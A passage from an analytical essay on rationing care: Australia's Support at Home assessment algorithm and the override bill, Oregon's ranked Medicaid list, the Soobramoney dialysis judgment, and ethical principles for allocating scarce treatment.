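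The department replied to the Ombudsman that it had tested the questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The department used people's answers in the trials to build the algorithm, which is different from testing whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level.

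The Ombudsman did not check whether the clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong. In August 2026 the Senate stated in a motion that the tool was "systematically under-assessing" older people's needs (full text in Australian Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026). That may be true, but neither the Ombudsman's report nor the review figures establish it.

A Senate committee has been examining the whole Support at Home program since three days after it began. The inquiry's terms of reference include what people pay towards their services, help for those in hardship, and the effect on hospitals (Parliament of Australia: *Support at Home Program*). *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), by the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged care system, lists flaws in the tool as one of several problems, along with long waits, rising prices and the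 design of the co-payments.

The committee's interim report, published in late November 2026, recommended that the government review the co-payments and that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. A wrong priority category can delay a person's care, but the number of places affects the queue as a whole more than the scoring does.

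### How far the override bill got

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since November 1, 2025, the right to be reassessed if they believe the algorithm was wrong.

The Senate passed the bill on July 2, 2026, as the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) reported that day and Wallace's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* (2026) confirms. Liao describes the bill as still before the Senate, while Thompson's *Senate Acts to Restore Human Oversight in Aged Care Assessments* welcomes "the passage of coalition led landmark legislation", which could suggest that it is already law.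 An Australian bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party, which voted against this one in the Senate, has a majority. The petition, which dates from August or later, accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House. In October the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to replace a result, and in November the committee was still asking for a change in the law, so the bill had not become law by late November.

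The government made smaller changes of its own. On the day of the Senate vote, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised a new form of oversight for disputed results. The department later added a procedure for complex cases that lets assessors change the information in the system and rerun the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thinks this is inefficient and avoids the deeper questions about the tool.

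Assessors can correct mistakes by editing the answers, but this is a poor substitute for an override. If the answers are accurate and the algorithm still assigns an unreasonable funding level, an assessor can change the level only by entering false answers. Doing this to help a client also corrupts the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm. An override would let the assessor keep the accurate answers and record the disagreement openly.

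The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

### What an override can and cannot do

Suppose the government has $10 million for home care, and one funding level costs $20,000 a year and the next level up costs $30,000. The algorithm puts everybody at the lower level, so the money pays for 500 people. Assessors then find that 50 of them need the higher level, and override the result.

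| | People at the higher level | People at the lower level | Total helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.0 million |
| 50 overrides, fixed budget | 50 | 425 | 475 | 10.0 million |
| 50 overrides, fixed number of places | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10.5 million |

If the budget is fixed, 25 people lose their place so that 50 others can have enough care. Nobody loses a place if the government fixes the number of places instead, but somebody must find another 500,000 dollars. Overrides under the bill would probably add more to costs than they save, because Aged Care Insite describes the bill as a remedy for results that underestimate a person's needs or priority, and few people would ask an assessor to reduce their funding. Some overrides could still save money, since some people may have a higher level than they need.

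When the number of places is fixed, overriding someone's priority costs no extra money but makes another person wait longer. This can still be worthwhile. If a man with motor neurone disease moves ahead of a woman whose condition is stable, he may get care while he can still benefit from it, and she may wait only a few weeks longer. Simulation studies have examined how many such exceptions a programme should allow.

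Part payment can also cancel the gain from moving to a higher level. If an assessor raises a person from a level worth 20,000 dollars to one worth 30,000, but only an interim place is available, the person gets 60 percent of the higher amount, or 18,000 dollars. This is less than the full payment at the original level, which was too low.

Merv Pether, from Townsville, had a similar problem. Thompson, his member of parliament, presented his case alongside the override bill. Pether already had a high funding level but received only 60 percent of the money, and he got the full amount after Thompson demanded a review. An override would not have helped him, because his level was not the problem. His case also suggests that pressure from a politician can get someone full funding sooner, which is unfair to people in the same position whose member of parliament has not heard of them.

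Overrides could help indirectly, by providing information. If assessors recorded each case where they thought the level was too low, and the cost of the level they would have chosen, the department could add up the differences. Ministers and parliament would then know roughly how much more money the programme would need to meet people's needs as professionals see them. At present, an assessor who disagrees has no decision to record, so this figure does not exist.

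### Arkansas and the question of motive

Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care for disabled and older people on Medicaid. Nurses still carried out the interviews but no longer used their own judgment to set the hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. The lawyer Kevin De Liban challenged the algorithm in court, and in 2018 a state judge stopped its use because Arkansas had not properly followed the procedure for making new rules.

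The court could stop the algorithm because Arkansas had skipped a procedural step, so the state remained free to adopt another one in the proper way. The same argument would probably be harder to make in Australia. According to an internal email from October 2025 in the papers of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the Aged Care Act requires delegates to set funding levels by the method in the official rules. Allowing assessors to override the algorithm would therefore require a change in the law.

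Some evidence from Australia also supports the view of Osman and colleagues that home care formulas are budgetary tools. The government chose the algorithm while preparing a budget, and Taylor Fry's review lists budget costings among the intended uses of the trial data. The department has described aged care funding as limited, and standardised assessment as a way to share it consistently and equitably.

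However, the government already controlled how many people it paid for by setting the number of places. The algorithm also gives it control over the average cost of a place, which assessors could previously raise by approving more people for the top level. A government could want this control to save money, treat people equally or fund more places with the same budget. The official papers do not show which of these mattered most. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may give people systematically less than experts would. If the independent review confirms this, the case for a savings motive will be much stronger.

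The government also plans computer-generated budgets for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed sees a close parallel with aged care, because the planned assessments turn a person's disability into scores and the weights in the algorithms are not public. In August 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing announced in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* that parliament had passed a wider reform of the scheme, which changes who can join and how people can use their funding. The government has been open about wanting to spend less on the NDIS. According to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026), the May budget forecast savings of 37.8 billion Australian dollars over four years, and critics doubted that the states would have alternative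 services ready in time. That forecast covers the reforms as a whole, so it does not show how much the government expects to save through the computer-generated budgets.

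## Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments: a computed order and a voted budget

Oregon ranks medical treatments, whereas Australia's algorithm ranks older people by need. An Oregon commission ranks pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and surgery, by importance, and the legislature decides how far down the list Medicaid will pay. Two people on Medicaid with the same condition therefore have the same coverage.

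The idea for the list came from two budget decisions in the 1980s. In the spring of 1986 Oregon was about $35 million short, and nearly half of the gap came from Medicaid. The Emergency Board, a committee of legislators that manages the budget between sessions, reduced payments to doctors and hospitals and tightened an income limit, so about 4,300 poor people lost their cover. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was also president of the state senate, helped lead the board. Kitzhaber (2024) remembers being astonished at how easy it was to make the cuts. Five months later he treated a man who had lost his cover in the cuts, stopped taking his blood pressure medicine because of the cost, and had a stroke.

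In 1987 the legislature stopped paying for transplants of bone marrow, hearts, livers and pancreases, and hardly anyone objected at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *A Transplant for Coby* (1987) reports that an estimated 34 transplants would have cost about $2.2 million that year. The state's welfare agency moved the money to four programmes that served more people, including one to give 1,500 women prenatal care.

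### Coby Howard and the emergency money

Coby Howard was a seven-year-old with leukaemia whose family was on Medicaid. In November 1987 a doctor told his mother that he could have a bone marrow transplant if she raised $100,000 in three weeks. Neighbours, churches and schools collected $70,000, and local television followed the campaign. But the leukaemia returned, the doctors had to postpone the operation, and Coby died on December 2. His mother said the transplant could not have gone ahead even with all the money. She had understood that it would give him a 50 percent chance of living, while a doctor at the hospital put it closer to 20 percent. It is therefore uncertain whether the state's refusal to pay caused his death, though he became the best-known victim of the policy.

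The Emergency Board met in January 1988 to consider a supplementary appropriation of $220,000. According to UPI (1988), this would have reopened the transplant programme for two months and paid for up to five patients. The board rejected it by nine votes to six.

Supporters argued that the patients needed the operations to survive and that the sum was small. Kitzhaber, who opposed the request, agreed that the state had the money but argued that the question was how to spend "the next available health care dollar". Infants were dying because their mothers lacked prenatal care, and people were dying of strokes because they could not afford blood pressure medicine. He also thought it unfair to give people on Medicaid an extra service when many equally poor people had no insurance. Vera Katz, the speaker of the lower house, objected to reopening a programme temporarily while the welfare department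 was still preparing its recommendations.

Kitzhaber's argument is a good criticism of how the state set its priorities but a weaker reason for refusing the $220,000, because the refusal did not give that money to anyone else. The 1987 cut had helped pay for prenatal care, whereas the 1988 vote led at first only to a study of health care for the needy. Kitzhaber says the episode led to the Oregon Health Plan of 1989, which eventually covered many more people, but the patients who needed transplants could not wait for it.

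The new plan opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line. It also barred the legislature from balancing the budget by removing people or paying doctors less, so the legislature could deal with a shortfall only by finding more money or covering fewer treatments. The ranked list was supposed to ensure that the least valuable treatments were cut first.

### The formula of 1990

An 11-member commission drew up the list. Five members were doctors, one was a public health nurse, one was a social worker, and four represented patients and those who pay for care. DiPrete and Coffman write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that there were few good studies of outcomes, so the commission began by asking hundreds of specialists what usually happened to patients with and without each treatment. It also surveyed 1,001 residents about how much different symptoms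 and limitations affected a person's health.

The first attempt combined this information in a cost/utility formula. In simplified form, it was:

score = extra cost of treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

A treatment's score is its cost divided by its benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by quality of life, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Treatments with low scores rank high because they cost less for each quality-adjusted year they provide.

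The following made-up figures show how a minor treatment can come out ahead of a life-saving one:

| | Dental cap | Emergency surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $12,000 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 20 |
| Benefit in quality-adjusted years | 0.2 | 16 |
| Score: cost per quality-adjusted year | $500 | $750 |

The surgery does 80 times as much good for its patient as a dental cap does but costs 120 times as much. For the $12,000 price of one surgery, the state could buy 120 caps and gain 24 quality-adjusted years instead of 16. If the aim is to get the most health for the money, the caps should come first. Most people would still save the patient who needs surgery.

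Baron and Ubel (2001) note in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that the real list similarly ranked life-saving surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy at about the same level as dental caps. The commissioners found this unacceptable and never sent the list to the legislature.

One possible explanation is that people care more about saving a life than about an equal total of small benefits. Baron and Ubel tested two others. In their first experiment, 70 people recruited online rated 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then saw a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven of them wanted to change the ranking, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. Baron and Ubel suggest that people looking at a ranking think mainly of the benefit to one patient and forget how many others the same money could treat. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation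 of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Their other explanation is that people exaggerate how bad minor conditions are when rating them on a scale. In an earlier study, participants rated a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100, or about one-twelfth as bad as death. Errors like this matter a great deal for cheap treatments. If the true gain from the dental cap is 0.01 instead of 0.05, its score rises from $500 to $2,500 and it falls well below the surgery on the list.

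Oregon may also have applied its own principle poorly. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 ranking with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found almost no correlation (−0.08). The episode is weaker evidence against ranking by cost-effectiveness than people often assume, because a list with better data might have looked quite different.

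### Categories and changes by hand

The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care, treatments that prevent death without full recovery, and preventive care for children. Infertility services came fifteenth, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost. Because appendicitis surgery was now in the first category, it could not rank beside a dental cap, whatever either cost.

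The 11 commissioners then reviewed the computer's first draft and moved individual items by hand. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* (2006), they adjusted about 75 percent of the lines on the list that came into use in 1994, so the final order was largely their judgment.

They consulted the public through 12 hearings, about 50 focus groups and the survey. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, found the process refreshingly open, but two-thirds of those who came to the community forums worked in health care and only 5 percent were on Medicaid. The people the list would affect had little direct part in these meetings, though organisations representing them were active.

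### The disability objection

In 1991 the commission ranked more than 700 items, and the legislature drew the first funding line at item 587. Oregon then needed a federal waiver to depart from Medicaid's normal rules. George H. W. Bush's administration refused the waiver in 1992 because it thought the list undervalued the lives of disabled people.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two treatments each cost $10,000 and give a patient 20 more years of life. The first restores full health, so its benefit is 20 quality-adjusted years and its score is $500. The second leaves the patient unable to walk. If survey respondents value that state at 0.6, its benefit is 12 quality-adjusted years and its score is $833. The second treatment ranks lower even though both save a life. The respondents who set that value may also know little about living with a disability. Oregon had dropped the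 formula by 1991, but its categories still put full recovery above partial recovery, and the state continued to use quality-of-life ratings within each category.

Bodenheimer calls the federal grounds "somewhat questionable" and adds that some Oregonians suspected that Bush did not want to be known as the "rationing president" in an election year. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, say the commissioners did not think their method was biased. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because a ranking that gives less weight to saving a disabled person's life can discriminate even if no one intends it.

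The commission had to remove the survey results. Bodenheimer describes a new version of the list based on the probability of death or disability with and without treatment. DiPrete and Coffman recall a narrower federal position, that only the prevention of death and the cost of treatment could count. They point out that because this ruled out most objective measures of health, the commissioners relied more on their own judgment, which brought many of the public's views back into the list.

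About 85 percent of the items stayed in almost the same place. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it started on February 1, 1994.

### Who ranks and who decides how much to spend

Kitzhaber describes the arrangement as a firewall. The commission ranks the treatments, and independent actuaries estimate what each costs. The legislature then votes a budget, which determines how far down the list the state pays. The legislature cannot change the order, so a legislator who wants to cover a treatment at line 600 must also find the money for everything above it. The legislature therefore makes the first-order decision described earlier, and the commission makes the second-order one.

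This prevents a patient group with influential friends from getting its treatment moved up the list by a vote. It also makes the legislature publicly responsible for what it leaves out, which it was not in 1986. But if the commission gets the order wrong, legislators have to wait for the commission to correct it.

The 1995 list had 745 lines. Severe head injuries were at the top, followed by insulin-dependent diabetes. Surgery for short-sightedness was at the bottom, with in vitro fertilisation three lines above it. Differences near the funding line were harder to defend. In 1997 the state covered treatment of warts, at line 578, but not surgery for an anal fistula (a painful abnormal channel near the anus), at line 579.

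The plan also paid again for organ transplants, which Oregon had cut in 1987 to save money, and the state's commission ranked liver transplants for some life-threatening conditions high. Kitzhaber had complained in 1988 that the state had no way of comparing transplants with other care, and the high ranking does not show that he was wrong to ask for one.

In 2006 the commission went back to using a formula. It puts treatments into nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes hardly any difference, and calculates:

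score = category weight × impact × effectiveness × need for treatment

Here a higher score is better. Impact is the sum of points for lost years of healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, the prevention of complications. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 5, and need is the share of cases that require treatment. A chronic disease with a category weight of 75, an impact of 16, an effectiveness of 3 and a need of 1 scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600. A cold-like illness that clears up by itself, with a category weight of 5, an impact of 3, an effectiveness of 2 and a need of 0.5, scores 5 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15.

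The new scores matched the commissioners' views much better. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) says the commissioners changed fewer than 5 percent of the lines by hand. This is probably partly because cost now only breaks ties, so a treatment can no longer rise just because it is cheap. But the ranking no longer shows where an extra dollar would do the most good, which Kitzhaber had asked in 1988.

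### Why moving the line saved so little

In 1996 the legislature moved the funding line up from 606 to 581. The next year it tried to move the line to 574, but the federal agency that oversees Medicaid allowed only 578. Health Economics Research's federally funded *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration* reports that the agency waited until May 1998 to approve a revised list with the line at 574. Moving the line is therefore of little use in a sudden shortfall, because it needs federal approval that may take months.

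Moving the cut-off a few lines would not have saved much in any case. In 1997 the 167 lines below the cut-off accounted for about 10 percent of the cost of the whole list, an average of 0.06 percent each. The 578 lines above it accounted for 90 percent, an average of 0.16 percent each. If lines near the cut-off cost something between these averages, moving it from 581 to 578 saved between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. To save 5 percent, the state would have had to drop between 30 and 85 more lines. DiPrete and Coffman wrote in 2007, when the cut-off was around line 530, that serious but treatable conditions began just above it. They also explain that much of the most expensive care ranks high and that the state pays for diagnosis wherever the cut-off falls.

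The saving was smaller still when measured against Oregon's old Medicaid programme. State administrators put it at about 2 percent over the first five years. The new programme covered some services that the old one had excluded, such as dental care for all members.

Patients could also get treatments that were officially not covered. Doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose real condition was below it. About 87 percent of members belonged to health plans that received a fixed monthly payment per person, and these plans could approve any treatment they were willing to pay for. Bodenheimer reports that one plan approved high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was below the line and had no proven benefit. This override cost $75,000, which the plan had to find in its own budget.

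### More people covered, then fewer

The plan greatly improved access at first. It added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. According to census figures, the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14 to 12 percent between 1991 and 1995, while the national share rose from 14 to 15 percent. State figures show a larger fall, from 18 to 11 percent. Ham (1998), in *Retracing the Oregon trail*, attributes this fall to economic growth as well as the plan.

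By Bodenheimer's figures, Oregon's Medicaid expansion seems to have been good value. From 1993 to 1996, enrolment grew by 39 percent and spending by 36 percent, so spending per member fell by about 2 percent, while across the country it rose by about 17 percent. Some of the difference may have come from healthier new members, who cost less to treat. The list played only a small part in paying for the expansion, and managed care and a cigarette tax mattered more.

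When money became tight, Oregon went back to limiting who got coverage. In 1999 Kitzhaber, by then governor, proposed dropping some treatments from the list and removing about 6,000 people through stricter eligibility checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Health Plan’s Prognosis Uncertain*. In 2002 the state designed a smaller package, OHP Standard, for adults whom federal law did not require it to cover. After a recession, the minutes of an Oregon Health Services Commission workgroup recorded that "squeezing the List" had made little difference compared with falling tax revenue. In 2008 almost 90,000 people were waiting for a chance to join, and the state chose 29,835 of them by lottery. About 30 percent of those chosen, roughly 9,000 people, applied and qualified.

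The 1989 plan had aimed to prevent this. Federal limits on how far the line could move, which DiPrete and Coffman blame, are only part of the explanation, because by their own account moving it much further would have denied poor people treatment for serious conditions. Alakeson (2008), in *Why Oregon went wrong*, similarly sees the plan's main weakness as its limited ability to control costs in hard times.

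In 2011 Oregon faced another crisis, a deficit of $3.5 billion, more than a third of it in Medicaid. Kitzhaber, who was governor again, writes that without new money the state would have had to remove tens of thousands of people from the program or cut payments to providers by nearly 40 percent. Instead, the state set up regional health organisations with fixed budgets and promised to slow the growth in costs in return for $1.9 billion from the federal government over five years. By his account, the organisations kept that promise without reducing benefits.

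The funding line has not moved since 2012, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*. The original plan committed the state to meeting budget limits by reducing benefits, although Kitzhaber now says that the list was never meant to contain costs. Another of his aims was to make legislators accountable.

### The end of the funding line

Oregon cannot use the line after January 1, 2027. The line depends on an exemption from federal Medicaid rules, which ends on that date under the waiver the federal government approved in 2022. The rules require a state to provide enough of each Medicaid service to achieve its purpose, and they generally forbid it to refuse a required service just because of the patient's diagnosis, as a list does when it covers a treatment for one condition but not another.

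The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services Moves from Waiver to State Plan Authority* (2022) explained that after 28 years the list no longer needed testing and would continue under the state's ordinary Medicaid plan. The agency later decided to phase it out. In 2025 a legislative committee declined to endorse that decision and backed a bill for a task force to study the effects, according to The Lund Report's *Decades-old Oregon health care cost control program will continue*.

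Both sides have since cited the same federal reply, from January 2026. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that, according to the reply, the state could no longer approve or deny a treatment because of its rank. Pac/West Lobby Group's attack on the phase-out, *Death of the Oregon Health Plan?* (2026), quotes a passage that lets the state keep using the list "to guide medical necessity criteria". These statements are compatible. The commission can still advise that a treatment seldom works, but the state must judge whether it is medically necessary and let the patient appeal. The state cannot refuse a treatment merely because it is at line 600 and funding ends at line 590.

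Supporters of the list value its public, evidence-based process. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), from COHO, a coalition of the regional health organisations, reports complaints that officials had not properly estimated the effects of the change. These organisations have a financial interest because they may have to pay for more treatment, but the complaint is reasonable. If the old estimate still holds, covering every item on the list would raise costs by about 11 percent. The actual increase should be smaller, because many of the excluded treatments do little good and would not count as necessary. In Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026), Kitzhaber objected to rushing the change through a 35-day session with one public hearing.

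The state mainly argues that federal law leaves it no choice. In a fact sheet, the Oregon Health Authority also promises that nobody will lose a treatment because of the change, unless new evidence shows that the treatment is harmful or ineffective, and that Medicaid will cover necessary care for more conditions, such as fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. The state's phase-out plan of April 2026 kept the January deadline (Oregon Health Authority (2026)), and its website still gave that date in July. On this timetable, the line was in its last weeks in December 2026. The commission will continue to advise on what is medically necessary.

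Oregon will still have to balance its budget. In July 2026 it was considering $421 million in Medicaid cuts, including fewer benefits and limits on treatments, according to KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026). Federal law requires states to cover some Medicaid services and lets them choose whether to cover others. Without the line, the legislature can still save money by dropping a whole optional service, as it did with transplants in 1987.

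## Who comes first when lives depend on it: the Soobramoney dialysis case and the ethics of priority

Oregon's commission ranks treatments without knowing who will need them, but a hospital with too few dialysis machines has to choose between particular patients. Most of those it turns away will die unless they can pay for treatment elsewhere. In 1997 South Africa's Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state must find the money to treat one such patient.

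Thiagraj Soobramoney was 41, unemployed, and had diabetes and heart disease. In 1996 he had a stroke and his kidneys failed. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood two or three times a week, could not cure him but could keep him alive. He paid for private sessions at about R1,000 each until his money ran out and he owed the clinic about R25,000. Addington, a state hospital in Durban, refused to treat him.

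### Twenty machines in Durban

Addington had 20 dialysis machines, some of them in poor condition. According to *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (Chaskalson, 1997), the unit was treating 85 patients when it should have handled about 60. It had one nurse for every 4.5 patients instead of the recommended one for every 2.5.

The hospital had guidelines for deciding who got dialysis when it could not treat everyone. It automatically admitted patients with acute kidney failure, whom dialysis can usually cure in four to six weeks. It admitted patients with chronic failure, which is irreversible, only if they were eligible for a kidney transplant, and then treated them until they got one. Only about 30 percent of patients with chronic failure qualified. Soobramoney was not eligible because the guidelines ruled out a transplant for patients with serious heart or vascular disease.

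The hospital wanted a bigger budget, but the provincial health department said it had no money. The department had overspent by R152 million in 1996–97 and expected to overspend by R700 million in the current year unless it cut services severely.

Soobramoney sued in July 1997 and lost in the High Court. In the Constitutional Court he relied on the right to life and on a clause saying that no one may be refused emergency medical treatment. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, held that an emergency is a sudden catastrophe. His example was an Indian case in which several hospitals turned away a man who had fallen off a train, although more than one of them could have taken him. Chronic kidney failure is a continuing condition, so Soobramoney had only the general right of access to health care, which depends on the state's available resources.

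His lawyers accepted that the clinic had no money to treat him, but argued that the state could give it more and had a duty to do so. Chaskalson replied that the state would then have to treat everyone in the same position, at about R60,000 a year each for two sessions a week. If the same principle covered every expensive treatment, the health budget would have to grow dramatically at the expense of other needs. He added that courts should be slow to interfere with rational decisions that politicians and doctors make in good faith. Nobody had argued that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them unfairly. The court dismissed the appeal on November 27, and Soobramoney died soon afterwards.

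Figures in the judgment allow a rough estimate of what treating everyone at Addington would have cost, though the judgment gives no total. If the 85 patients were the 30 percent who qualified, about 200 others did not. If the roughly 130 transplant candidates on a different form of dialysis are also counted as qualified, the number left out rises to about 500. Treating these 200 to 500 people would have cost between R12 million and R30 million a year, excluding new machines, or 2 to 4 percent of the overspending the province expected. The province could perhaps have found this sum, so the court's stronger argument was that many other groups of patients would have had an equally good claim.

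Soobramoney also suggested keeping the clinic open longer, since some of its nurses were taking extra shifts at other hospitals. Each session took four hours, and cleaning the machine took another two. Running day and night, 20 machines could therefore have provided 560 sessions a week, enough for about 185 patients at three sessions each, so the number of patients the clinic could treat was limited partly by staffing. Chaskalson answered that overtime would cost money and that the machines were already wearing out.

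### Four patients and one place

Addington could have chosen its patients in other ways. Imagine that it has one free place and these four applicants:

| Patient | Applied in | Can survive untreated for | Years gained with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 24 | April | six months | 8 |
| Man, 41 | March | two weeks | 2 |
| Man, 52 | February | three months | 15 |
| Woman, 63 | January | two months | 10 |

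The 52-year-old man gets the place if the aim is to gain the most years of life. Treating the sickest first favours the 41-year-old man, treating the youngest first favours the 24-year-old woman, and first come, first served favours the 63-year-old woman. A lottery gives each of them a 25 percent chance. A computer could apply any of these rules to the same data, but the data cannot show which rule is right.

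*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) compares eight such principles and finds none of them sufficient alone. It also rejects the idea that doctors can avoid the choice by relying on "medical need". A doctor can estimate how long a patient will live, but how much that should count is a moral judgment.

### The greatest benefit

Addington's guidelines mostly aimed at the greatest benefit. In one year, the hospital could use a single dialysis place to cure eight to 13 patients with acute kidney failure, one after another, or to keep one patient like Soobramoney alive. Chaskalson defended the guidelines because they helped more people and made it more likely that those treated would be cured.

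The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in this way. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek objects that they are not worse for anyone, since each of the six would lose only one life and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. He also argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody, so a third party may save David too. Taurek thinks somebody who cares equally about all six should toss a coin, and he would do the same if the larger group had 50 people.

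In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) challenged the inference from what David may do to what a third party may do. He argued that people may be allowed to give their own survival extra weight, but that a stranger does not share that permission. He also argued that saving more people is a way of treating them equally, because if each person counts for one, five people count for more than one. This argument seems right to me only in the sense that most readers will share it.

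 Taurek's opponents have not found an argument that would move somebody who refuses to add up losses in the first place.

Taurek himself makes an exception that matters for public services. He imagines a coastguard captain who can rescue either the many people at the north end of an island or the few at the south end. The ship belongs to all of them, so the captain should follow a policy they could all have accepted in advance. If 90 people will be in the north and ten in the south, and nobody knows who will be where, a rule of saving the larger group gives everyone a 90 percent chance of rescue, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. But people who already live in the south have no chance under the larger-group rule, and Taurek thinks they could fairly object.

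Healthy taxpayers who do not know what illness they will get have good reason to accept Addington's guidelines. Somebody who, like Soobramoney, already has diabetes and heart disease is more like an islander in the south. The agreement therefore justifies the guidelines better to the public as a whole than to him.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position. It accepts that numbers count but allows a coin toss when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance can then matter more than saving one more person. The same reasoning would support a lottery between applicants whose scores differ by a point.

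### The worst off

Soobramoney was close to death, so treating the sickest first would have put him near the front. Persad and colleagues consider this rule inherently flawed when a shortage is permanent. If a hospital gives a liver to the patient who is sickest today, a patient whose disease is progressing more slowly may later be even worse off and find no liver available. The rule works in an emergency room because staff can usually treat the other patients afterwards.

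Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, reply that this shows only that other considerations compete with present need. A patient in severe pain has an urgent claim, even if someone else will suffer more next year. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010), in *Standing By Our Principles*, answer that the procedures in question extend life rather than relieve pain, and that their critics simply assume the sickest patient has the greatest need. Kerstein and Bognar are more convincing on whether present need matters at all. But Addington had a lasting shortage, and treating the sickest first would have filled the unit with patients who needed dialysis for the rest of their lives.

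The worst off could also be those who have had the fewest years of life. Persad and colleagues build their "complete lives system" around this idea, and also consider prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries between similar patients. The system gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and less to infants and older people. Soobramoney was slightly older than that, but his prognosis would have counted against him more than his age.

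The low priority for infants is hard to explain, since they have lived the fewest years. Persad and colleagues argue that a teenager's death wastes years of care and education and cuts short plans that a baby does not yet have. Kerstein and Bognar object that a 40-year-old surgeon has had even more training. They also point to a survey that Persad and colleagues had cited in support of their system, in which 76 percent of respondents would treat a five-year-old first and only 13 percent a 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues reply that only the care and education to which everyone is entitled should count. This answers the objection about the surgeon but does not address the survey.

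Combining principles in a formula creates further problems. Kerstein and Bognar proposed a way to balance years of life against the number of lives, and Persad and colleagues tested it on a choice between saving two people for 30 years each and 80 people for a week each:

- Years of life: 60 against 1.6, which favours the two people by a factor of 37.5.
- Lives: 80 against 2, which favours the 80 people by a factor of 40.

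Forty is larger, so the formula saves 80 people for a week and lets two people die who could have lived another 30 years. The first ranking by Oregon's commissioners produced similar results. Persad and colleagues call their system a framework, not an algorithm. This avoids such results but leaves the hard cases to the people who apply it.

They also say it would be premature to use the system for health care as a whole. A heart refused to one patient becomes available to another, whereas money refused to one patient can be spent on many other things. A dialysis machine is more like money than like a heart, because a government can buy another one.

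### Lotteries and queues

A lottery gives everyone the same chance, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. The main objection is that it ignores differences that seem to matter, such as whether a patient would gain 40 years or four months. Persad and colleagues suggest that a lottery could still ensure that no patient is ruled out because of age or prognosis. A compromise is to weight the lottery, so that a patient with a poor prognosis has a small chance instead of none.

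A lottery is hard to use for dialysis because places rarely open up. If Addington had drawn 85 names from about 285 patients, Soobramoney would have had a 30 percent chance of getting a place. But most of the winners would not have been eligible for a transplant, so they would have kept their places until they died, leaving very few for the next year's patients, including those whom a few weeks of treatment could cure.

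The American Thoracic Society has defended first come, first served as a natural lottery for intensive care beds. It also spares doctors from taking a patient off a machine because a stronger candidate has arrived. Persad and colleagues object that it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and do not have to arrange time off work or childcare. An online queue removes the need to travel but still favours people with a phone and a good connection. A programme can reduce this advantage by drawing lots among everyone who applies in the same month.

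### The patient people know about

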